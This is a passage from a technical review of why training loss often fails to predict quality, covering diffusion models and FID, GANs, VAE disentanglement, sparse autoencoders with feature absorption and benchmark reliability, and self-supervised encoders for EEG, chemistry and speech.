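It is less clear how much the reversal matters. Song and colleagues say that the images from their two kinds of model had no obvious difference in visual quality, so a rise of two or three points in FID may be too small to see.

Likelihood and FID agree much better when the training loss stays the same. Nichol and Dhariwal trained models of four sizes with the hybrid loss, and both measures improved with more compute. Longer training also improved both. But two ImageNet models in the table have the same likelihood, 3.57, and very different FIDs, 19.2 and 56.7.

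Even among models trained with the same kind of loss, likelihood and FID don't always agree. Each of Song and colleagues' training methods gives a group of four models per dataset, which can be compared in six pairs. In three of the four groups, likelihood and FID put five of the six pairs in the same order. In the fourth, trained with the original loss on ImageNet, they put all six in opposite orders, though the four models were only 0.04 bits and about half an FID point apart.

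### Why the weights matter

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the common diffusion losses differ only in how much weight they give to each noise level. All of them have the form

L = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ

where ε is the noise added to the image, ε̂ is the network's prediction of it, and λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. A high λ means little noise. The variational bound gives every level the same weight, w(λ) = 1. The simplified loss, with the cosine noise schedule that Nichol and Dhariwal introduced, has w(λ) = sech(λ/2), which peaks at λ = 0 and falls away on both sides.

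At λ = 10, the noise is smaller than one brightness level out of 256, so it is invisible. The simplified loss gives this level 1.3% of its maximum weight, while the bound gives it full weight. A compression scheme has to reproduce such details exactly, which takes many bits. In the CIFAR-10 model with the best samples, Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the code length described differences too small to see. Training on the bound therefore puts much of the emphasis on details that hardly affect how an image looks, and less on the noisier levels, where the overall structure takes shape.

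Kingma and Gao tested a family of weights that stay high down to a chosen noise level and then fall off. Moving the cut-off from λ = 2 to λ = 5, which gives more weight to faint noise, worsened FID on ImageNet from 1.68 to 1.94. The usual sech weighting gave 1.85. They also proved that if the weight never falls as the noise increases, the loss is equivalent to the variational bound on images with noise added. This loss still measures a likelihood, but mostly of noisy images whose finest details are gone.

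If the weights cause the trade-off, a model that uses different networks for different noise levels should be able to avoid it. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing models in this way, without further training. It uses EDM, which was built for image quality, at high noise levels, then switches to VDM, which was trained for likelihood, at low ones.

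| Model on CIFAR-10 | Negative log-likelihood (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| EDM, then VDM | 2.63 | 2.01 |

The combination matched the better model on each measure. Esfandiari and colleagues tried ten switching points and highlighted the best, so the combination's tiny leads over the two original models mean little, but selection can't explain why its FID was more than seven points lower than VDM's. This is strong evidence that good likelihood and good samples are compatible, and that the conflict comes from how a single network divides its capacity.

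Noise in the training signal also causes part of the damage. Nichol and Dhariwal at first got better likelihoods from the hybrid loss than from training on the bound, because the bound's gradients were too noisy. They fixed this by sampling the noise levels with the largest loss terms more often. A similar correction by Song and colleagues lowered one likelihood-trained model's FID on ImageNet from 17.75 to 11.15, though the original loss still did better, at 8.34. *Variance-Aware Adaptive Weighting for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) extends the idea by adjusting the weights during training to even out the variance across noise levels, and reports the best FID of the methods it compares.

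Other recent results mostly support the weighting explanation. *Loss Functions in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10, a weighted loss gave better FID than the bound, both for networks that predict the noise and for those that predict velocity (a combination of noise and image). *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) compares each model's loss at each noise level with the lowest loss any model could achieve there. This minimum isn't zero, because even a perfect model can't always tell exactly what noise was added. Models with a poor fit at high noise produced worse images. Among those that fitted high noise well, a larger gap above the minimum over a range of intermediate levels went with a better FID, apparently because those models fitted slightly lower noise levels better. That comparison covers only four models.

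*Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) is a partial exception. It reports that a new likelihood-based loss improved both likelihood and FID over standard training, but it warns that its likelihoods aren't directly comparable with those in other papers, which calculate them differently.

### Adversarial losses

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, give the original objective, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

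E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

A GAN's minimax objective equals 2 log 0.5, or −1.39, if the discriminator gives every image a probability of 0.5 of being real. That happens when the generator is perfect, but also when the discriminator is too weak to recognise bad images. Each run has its own discriminator, so a generator with a lower loss than another may only have been trained against a weaker one. The discriminator also changes at every step, which makes losses hard to compare even within one run. Some image encoders, covered in a later section, also have losses measured against a changing target. These problems follow from the formula, which doesn't show how often GAN losses rank real runs wrongly.

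GANs don't provide a likelihood, so researchers sometimes estimated one by placing a small Gaussian around each of several thousand samples and measuring how well the resulting distribution fitted test images. Theis and colleagues show that this method can fail badly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it gave a simple clustering model a higher score than samples from the true distribution (313 nats against 243).

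### Faults of the sample-quality scores

Good-looking samples can hide a loss of diversity. Li and Malik argue that sample quality used to be a reasonable guide because models trained for likelihood had to cover all the training data. A GAN can leave out whole categories of images and use all its capacity on the rest, and a person looking at a page of samples is unlikely to notice.

FID depends partly on diversity, through the covariance of the features, but *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) objects that it combines quality and diversity in one number. Nichol and Dhariwal measured them separately, using precision (how many generated images resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the variety in the real images the model covers). BigGAN-deep, a GAN, had a better FID than their smaller diffusion model (4.06 against 6.92) but covered less of the variety in the real images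 (recall of 0.59 against 0.72).

Memorisation is a more serious problem. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) notes that FID gives a very good score to a model that has memorised a small sample of images, and *PALATE* (2025) says that FID and similar scores generally fail to detect memorisation. The lookup table would therefore do well on FID, especially since researchers usually compare generated images with the training set. Ho and colleagues' model had an FID of 3.17 against the training set but 5.24 against the test set. Held-out likelihood detects a pure lookup table, but not one mixed with 1% of a good model.

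FID also depends on which image features Inception v3 detects. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that people judged images from diffusion models to be more realistic than those from GANs, while scores based on Inception consistently ranked the diffusion models lower. It recommends replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer image encoder. So when likelihood and FID disagree, FID isn't always the more reliable measure.

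Small changes in FID are also hard to interpret. Nichol and Dhariwal found that using more generated images lowered it by about two points, so scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that combining the predictions of several diffusion models in an ensemble improved the training loss but did not consistently improve FID. When the researchers added small random errors to a model's predictions, about as large as the differences an ensemble makes, FID changed erratically.

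## Disentanglement and sparse autoencoders

Two models can have exactly the same loss even when they have learned completely different things, unlike the image generators, which differed in both loss and sample quality. This can happen when researchers want a model to describe its data by separate, meaningful factors, such as the shape, colour and position of an object, but train it only to reproduce the data. The problem affects variational autoencoders, which are mostly used on images, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the inner workings of language models. In both cases, no term in the loss depends on what the factors mean.

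### The objective of a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. For each image, the encoder gives a probability distribution q(z|x) over possible lists. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the average E is over lists drawn from q(z|x). The first term is higher the better the decoder reproduces the image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior p(z). The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the latent variables are independent. The whole expression is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The training loss is its negative, a variational bound like the one for diffusion models.

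Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one factor in the image changes only one latent variable. The best-known method, the β-VAE, multiplies the divergence term by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the latent variables harder towards an independent prior, which researchers hope will also separate the factors.

### The rotation argument

Suppose a model draws squares, and that z₁ sets the size of the square and z₂ its brightness. Both are independent standard Gaussian variables. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

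u₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Each new variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent, so u has the same distribution as z. A second decoder can take u, undo the rotation with z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and draw the same square as the first decoder. The two models generate every image with the same probability, so they have the same likelihood on any training or held-out data. But in the second model, making the square larger changes both latent variables, and neither represents size or brightness alone.

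Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version. For any prior with a density and two or more independent variables, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. For a uniform prior, which rotation alone would change, such a transformation can convert each variable into a Gaussian one, rotate them, and convert them back.

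The theorem shows that no method can work for every possible dataset, but a particular method might still work on real images. Most VAEs, for example, allow only independent noise in each latent variable, and rotating the variables usually breaks that independence. The ELBO can therefore be higher for some choices of latent directions even when the likelihood is the same for all of them. These directions aren't guaranteed to match the factors people care about, so only experiments can show whether a method finds those factors.

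### Testing thousands of models

For *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, the researchers trained more than 14,000 models. They used six variants of the VAE, six strengths of the penalty that each variant adds, 50 seeds and eight datasets, all with the same network architecture. The factors behind every image were known, so they could score each model for disentanglement in seven ways. To compute one of these scores, the mutual information gap (MIG), they took the two latent variables that carry the most information about a factor and subtracted the smaller amount of information from the larger. They divided the difference by the factor's entropy and averaged the results over all factors. A high score means that each factor has its own latent variable.

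The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average across datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Runs with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

An engineer without labels would need another way to find the good seeds. Locatello and colleagues computed rank correlations between the disentanglement scores and several label-free quantities, including the reconstruction error, the divergence term and the ELBO. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that using these quantities to choose models was unlikely to work. One disentanglement score was more closely related to them on most datasets, but it agreed poorly with the other scores.

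Settings that worked on one labelled dataset were also of little use on others. When the researchers chose settings by one score on one dataset and reran them there with a new seed, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 81.9% of the time. This fell to 59.6% on a different dataset, and to 52.7%, barely better than chance, when the score was different too.

The added penalties mostly worked as intended. Raising β made latent variables sampled from the encoder less dependent on one another. But researchers usually represent an image by the mean of the encoder's distribution, and in β-VAEs the dimensions of that mean became more dependent on one another as β rose.

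Disentanglement scores can also disagree with each other. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally disentangled when each latent variable is changed in turn. The first scores higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77), which is based on how useful each latent variable is for predicting each factor. The two scores usually agree well, so this pair is an extreme case, but a researcher who used only one score could choose a different model depending on which score it was.

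### Weak supervision makes the loss informative

The rotation argument assumes that the model is trained only on single images. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, trained half of their models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without labelling which one. Only one latent variable has to change between the two images if the variables are disentangled, but many have to change if they are mixed. A loss that makes the two images share most of their latent variables therefore penalises mixing, so the disentangled and mixed solutions no longer have the same loss.

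Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs on images of a simulated robot finger and a cube, using ten seeds for each of 108 configurations. Seven factors varied across the images, such as the angles of the finger's joints and the colour of the cube. Among the models trained on pairs of images, a higher ELBO and a lower reconstruction error both correlated strongly with better MIG and DCI scores, so an engineer could choose a well-disentangled model without labels. Of these models, 29% had a DCI score above 99%. The models trained on single images were less disentangled.

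These correlations pool models with different configurations, so they don't show how well the loss separates seeds of a single configuration. The method also needs pairs that differ in one factor, which are easy to produce in a simulator but harder to find among ordinary photographs.

Dittadi and colleagues also found that none of their models captured all seven factors when they used the network architecture from the earlier study. The cube's rotation and the angle of the lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change few pixels and so hardly affect the reconstruction error. A larger network solved this for most models.

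### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap slightly so the model can store more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the separate concepts. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder adds up one direction per non-zero entry to rebuild x. The entries of h are called latents, and researchers hope each will stand for one concept a person can recognise.

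Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard loss for an SAE as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a weight λ, and it keeps most of them at zero. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of non-zero latents per token. Some newer designs have no such penalty and simply keep the k largest latents.

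Sparsity is only a proxy for whether an SAE's latents are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. It would be a lookup table of activations, like the table of training images in the previous section.

Another problem is that the loss measures the error in reconstructing the activations, which are mixtures of features (the concepts and their directions), rather than the error in reconstructing the features themselves, which nobody knows. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the gap between these two errors and shows that it is zero if the SAE has recovered the features perfectly.

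A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations fairly well while recovering very few of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. One common design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which most researchers would consider fairly good, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match among its latents (a cosine similarity above 0.8). When some features were more common than others, the SAEs recovered between 7% and 43% of the features, depending on the design, but almost all of these were the most common ones.

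### Feature absorption

A small example shows how the sparsity penalty can make latents less meaningful. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, at right angles to s and both of length 1. The activations for "sun" are then s, and those for "short" are s + t, since "short" also starts with S. An SAE with two latents can describe these words in two ways:

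| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | s | s |
| Direction of latent 2 | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Latent values for "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty for "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty because it needs only one latent for "short". Its first latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", because the latent for "short" has absorbed part of the general one. In the rotation example the two solutions had equal likelihood, but here the less meaningful one has the lower loss.

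If a quarter of all words start with S and 5% are the word "short", absorption reduces the average penalty from 0.30λ to 0.27λ. The "starts with S" latent then misses a fifth of the words it should detect.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the loss when one feature appears only with another. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four features, one present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only with the common one, the SAE merged the two as in the table but still recovered the other two.

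Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in SAEs for real language models. In one trained on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The "short" latent contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general one, but its value was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

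They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. This is a problem for using a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive behaviour, because the latent may work on every example a researcher checks but fail on others.

When L0 is set too low, an SAE with the wrong features can also have a lower reconstruction error than a correct one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares trained SAEs with one built by hand from the true features of an artificial dataset. When both had fewer active latents than the data had active features, the trained SAEs had a lower reconstruction error, even though their latents looked little like the true features. A latent that mixes several features can make up for some of the features the SAE has to leave out.

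### Reconstruction and interpretability in SAEBench

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have to test SAEs indirectly. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. They measured each in eight ways. One is loss recovered, which shows how much of the language model's ability to predict text survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

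(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the language model's normal cross-entropy, H* is its cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its cross-entropy when the activations are set to zero. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting this score or the squared error against L0.

The other tests ask whether the latents are useful or understandable:

- Automated interpretability: a language model writes a description of a latent, then uses it to predict which texts activate that latent.
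- Sparse probing: a simple classifier has to recognise a concept from one or a few latents.
- Absorption: a test based on the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues.
- RAVEL: changing some latents should alter one fact about a thing but not others, such as the country Paris is in but not the language people speak there.
- Unlearning: suppressing some latents should remove knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.
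- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): switching off the latents for gender, for example, should improve a biased classifier that is meant to recognise professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): switching off the latents for one class should harm the classifier for that class but not those for others.

Among the Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth, but in the usual range of L0 it was best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Gated did better than p-anneal on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

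The measures agreed more on which design was worst. ReLU, the oldest design, scored lowest on loss recovered and on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Reconstruction was therefore enough to identify a design that was poor on most tests, but not to identify the best one.

The size of the SAE had a similar effect. More latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but worsened absorption and, in most designs, SCR. A larger SAE has more room for specific latents, like the one for "short", which can absorb parts of general ones. In the Matryoshka design, absorption became only slightly worse and SCR generally improved.

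Matryoshka SAEs give different results because they are trained with a different loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them as a series of nested SAEs, named after Russian dolls. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations using only the first few latents, the next using more, and so on up to the full list. In the earlier example, if "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes much later, the smallest SAE has no "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to respond to "short" or the reconstruction will get worse. These extra requirements make the full SAE slightly worse at reconstruction for the same L0, so it looks worse on the usual curve.

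*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the change doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs. The problem is common among SAEs. Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs that differ only in their random seed share about 30% of their features. A later section describes language models that have the same loss but different abilities.

The Matryoshka design often had no advantage when L0 was above 200, and its lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

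### Interpretability and usefulness

Measures of an SAE's interpretability and usefulness don't always agree either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs (not including Matryoshka) and six sparsity levels. They compared automated interpretability with steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to make the language model write about a concept. A language model graded the resulting text on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

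Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the two measures put about 65% of pairs in the same order. τ varied with sparsity, from 0.54 for SAEs with an L0 of about 50 to 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. Each of these values comes from only 15 SAEs, and τ differed significantly from zero only at the sparsest of the six levels. The data support a link in very sparse SAEs but can't show whether it disappears or reverses in the others.

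Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the language model's confidence in its next token, which at least roughly doubled the steering scores. The correlation between interpretability and improvement in steering score was −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively, which is more than the result supports. They measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score, so SAEs with low original scores could improve more easily. The more interpretable SAEs tended to have higher original scores, which by itself would lower the correlation. The comparison doesn't show whether interpretable SAEs still steered better after the selection.

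### Checking the benchmark itself

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluates six of the tests in SAEBench, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. Chanin had previously worked on SAEBench and on the study of absorption.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different seeds, to see how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful. He then took 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and ran the tests that could be applied to them. True quality here is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the features that best match them. SCR and TPP scores also depend on how many latents the tester chooses to switch off.

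| Test | Average score on one real SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation (ρ) with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not tested |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.004 | not tested |

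The correlation for sparse probing applies to single features that the SAE was large enough to learn. Better SAEs had higher SCR scores when 10 latents were switched off, but the trend reversed at 500. Even with 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, ranking SAEs by reconstruction error also placed worse ones above better ones.

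The table's correlation for TPP with 500 latents is weaker evidence for the metric than it looks, because the correlation was even higher, +0.71, when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to learn. With 10 latents, the usual setting for this comparison, TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03. On real language-model activations, the SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents also fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

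This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but does not overturn it. Besides SCR and TPP, they came first on three other measures: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit absorption, which he regards as a check for one specific fault rather than a measure of overall quality. The nested design should reduce that fault, however. Sparse probing followed true quality fairly well, though scores in SAEBench differed little between designs. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better in general.

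Small improvements are much harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. He could confidently tell the differences between versions from chance on only 7 of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine others, including SCR with 10 latents and sparse probing with one, a different version scored best with each seed. If a researcher had trained each version only once, their choice of the best one would have depended largely on luck.

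The metrics' rankings also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but 0.08 across the four Matryoshka versions. These averages are rough because each group had only four SAEs. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other metric, but that doesn't necessarily make it more relevant for choosing between similar designs.

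The audit can't show that the remaining tests are right. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could be checked against known features. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and a test of causal editing. A test can give almost the same score every time without distinguishing a trained SAE from a random one.

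## Pretraining loss and transfer in self-supervised encoders

Sparse autoencoders are tools for studying an existing model, but most encoders are used to make up for a shortage of labelled data. A hospital may have thousands of hours of brain recordings but only a few hours in which a doctor has marked the seizures. Engineers can train an encoder on all the recordings without labels, a step called pretraining, and then use the labelled hours to teach it to detect seizures.

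An encoder turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. In self-supervised pretraining, engineers hide part of each input and train the model to predict the hidden part from the rest, so the correct answers come from the data. Engineers usually care about transfer, meaning how much the encoder helps with other tasks, and not about the predictions.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

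Researchers measure transfer mainly by linear probing and fine-tuning. In linear probing, they freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier or regressor on its embeddings, which shows how well a very simple model can predict from them. In fine-tuning, they also train the encoder's weights, which shows how good a starting point the encoder is.

Linear probing and fine-tuning often rank encoders differently. *LaBraM at Scale* compares 26 pretrained encoders for EEG recordings on 23 classification tasks, and the two tests put 80 of the 325 possible pairs (24.6%) in opposite orders. For example, CodeBrain beat REVE Large by 0.8 points with a linear probe but lost by 2.2 points after fine-tuning. No ranking by pretraining loss could match both tests on any of those 80 pairs, so anyone who claims that a loss predicts transfer has to specify which test they mean.

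### Predicting an embedding

Many self-supervised models predict the hidden data directly, such as the missing pixels of an image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts the embedding of the hidden part. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, give the loss of V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, as

L = E‖g(f(x), δ) − f̄(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the video, y is the hidden part and δ gives the positions of the hidden regions. The encoder f, called the student, embeds the visible part, and the predictor g uses that embedding to predict the embedding of the hidden part. A second encoder, f̄, called the teacher, produces the target embedding. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target embeddings.

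The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. After each training step, its weights θ̄ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

where m is just below 1. Training lowers the loss only by adjusting the student and the predictor, but the teacher follows, so the targets change throughout training.

If the student gives every video the same vector c, the teacher ends up doing so too, and the predictor only has to output c. The loss is then zero, its lowest possible value, but a linear probe can only give the same answer for every video. This failure is called collapse.

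Less extreme changes can also make the loss misleading. If the student, teacher and predictor all shrink their outputs to a tenth, the loss falls to a tenth too. The embeddings still contain the same information, and a linear probe can undo the change with weights ten times as large. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes partial collapse, in which the embeddings use only a few of their dimensions, and says that the losses of recent JEPAs correlate weakly with later performance and may not fall steadily during training.

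The slow teacher usually prevents complete collapse, but in one experiment from *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), one of three seeds collapsed.

### Shortcuts with a moving target

An encoder can also learn something real but not very useful. Xie and Alanwar analyse a JEPA with a squared-error loss. If t is the target embedding and the predictor is as good as possible, the loss equals

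E Var[t | f(x)]

which is the average variance left in the target once the student's embedding is known. Any embedding that keeps everything needed to predict t reaches the minimum. If filling in colours and textures from neighbouring patches is enough to predict t, then recognising objects doesn't lower the loss. A student that learns only colours and textures also gives rise to a teacher that produces only colours and textures, which makes the shortcut work even better.

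To test this, they trained small image encoders on photographs from 100 classes. They hid either randomly scattered patches, which are easy to fill in from their neighbours, or four large blocks, which are not. They repeated the experiment with a frozen teacher from one of the block runs.

| Target | Probe accuracy, scattered patches (%) | Probe accuracy, four blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 42.1 | 61.2 |
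| Frozen | 67.3 | 68.8 |

Freezing the teacher reduced the gap from 19 points to 1.5. Xie and Alanwar had decided before training that a gap of 8 points or less would support their explanation. But they used only one frozen teacher, which had already learned good features from the block masks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap shrank because the teacher was frozen or because its features were good. They also used only two seeds for each type of mask.

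### Encoders that got worse as their loss fell

The EEG encoders in *LaBraM at Scale* show reversals even though their targets are fixed, so a moving target can't be the only problem. A separate network, frozen before pretraining begins, converts each short piece of signal into one of a fixed set of codes, and the encoder predicts the codes of the hidden pieces. An encoder that gave every recording the same embedding would predict the codes badly, so collapse can't lower the loss.

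Even so, Atom-L, the EEG encoder from the first section, lost about two points of fine-tuned accuracy while its pretraining loss fell. A smaller encoder, Molecule-B, did worse on linear probes as well. Its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 between epochs 9 and 49, while its average accuracy fell from 52.98% to 51.71%. (The losses of the two encoders aren't comparable, because each was trained to predict a different set of codes.)

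Atom-L's decline is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the earlier of its two checkpoints because it had the highest fine-tuning score of those they tested (59.05%), and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Overfitting may also explain some of the decline, since the losses appear to come from the training data, which the encoder had seen up to 50 times.

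The chemistry study, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, used held-out data. Its encoders learned to fill in missing symbols in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. The researchers then tested how well the encoders predicted 36 molecular properties. In one experiment, they compared 17 checkpoints of a model with 4.87 million parameters, from before training to the end of the fourth epoch.

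For 26 of the 36 tasks, linear-probe performance tended to get worse as the held-out loss fell. Fine-tuned performance levelled off early. Downstream performance, averaged over groups of tasks, peaked before the end of the first pass through the training data.

The pretraining loss also fell when the researchers measured it on molecules from the test tasks. The encoder was getting better at filling in these molecules while its embeddings became less useful for predicting their properties, so differences between the pretraining and test molecules probably don't explain the worse predictions.

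The 26 tasks are not independent evidence, because all the checkpoints come from one run and 24 of the 36 tasks are quantum chemistry properties. The researchers also tried two alternatives to the loss, one based on its curvature and one on the gradients of the pretraining and downstream tasks, but neither predicted performance reliably.

The same study found that the loss matched test results much better across models of different sizes. Among seven models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters, a lower loss usually went with better results on both tests. The loss was therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a model size but a poor one for deciding when to stop training. This reverses the usual pattern, in which loss is more reliable for comparing checkpoints of one run than for comparing different models. Because the largest model was more than 3,000 times the size of the smallest, the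 study doesn't show that the loss could choose between two models of similar size.

### An earlier result from speech

Robertson and Dunbar (2023), in *Bigger is not Always Better*, found that whether a speech encoder's loss agreed with its quality depended on how long they trained it. They varied how much sound each encoder could use at once, from 2 to 128 frames of 10 milliseconds. They measured quality by how often two examples of the same speech sound had less similar embeddings than two different sounds.

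Robertson and Dunbar trained most of their encoders with contrastive predictive coding. The model must pick out its own embedding of an upcoming frame from a set of M embeddings, most of them from other frames. The target changes during training, as in a JEPA, but a collapsed encoder can't do better than guessing, which gives a loss of log M rather than zero. They also trained some models with BEST-RQ, which predicts fixed codes for hidden frames.

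| Frames of context | Contrastive, 200 epochs: loss | Error (%) | Contrastive, 500 epochs: loss | Error (%) | Fixed codes: loss | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.010 | 15.6 | 1.866 | 13.4 | 0.045 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 14.2 | 1.860 | 13.0 | 0.072 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 2.008 | 15.1 | 1.884 | 14.0 | 0.074 | 24.5 |
| 16 | 2.010 | 15.3 | 1.840 | 14.4 | 0.050 | 26.6 |
| 32 | 2.013 | 14.8 | 1.793 | 14.3 | 0.055 | 26.1 |
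| 64 | 2.052 | 16.9 | 1.823 | 14.7 | 0.059 | 28.0 |
| 128 | 2.043 | 17.7 | 1.804 | 15.0 | 0.062 | 25.2 |

All losses were measured on validation data. After 200 epochs, models with lower loss tended to have lower error (Spearman's ρ = +0.74). After 500 epochs, models with lower loss tended to have higher error (ρ = −0.64), and with fixed codes ρ was −0.75. The fixed-code model with the lowest loss had the second-highest error, and the one with the lowest error had the second-highest loss.

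None of the three correlations is statistically significant, because with seven runs ρ must be at least 0.79 in absolute value. The 200-epoch figures are averages over five runs for each context length, but the others come from single runs. The correlations are a reason to doubt the loss as a guide to transfer, but they don't prove that lower loss goes with worse transfer.

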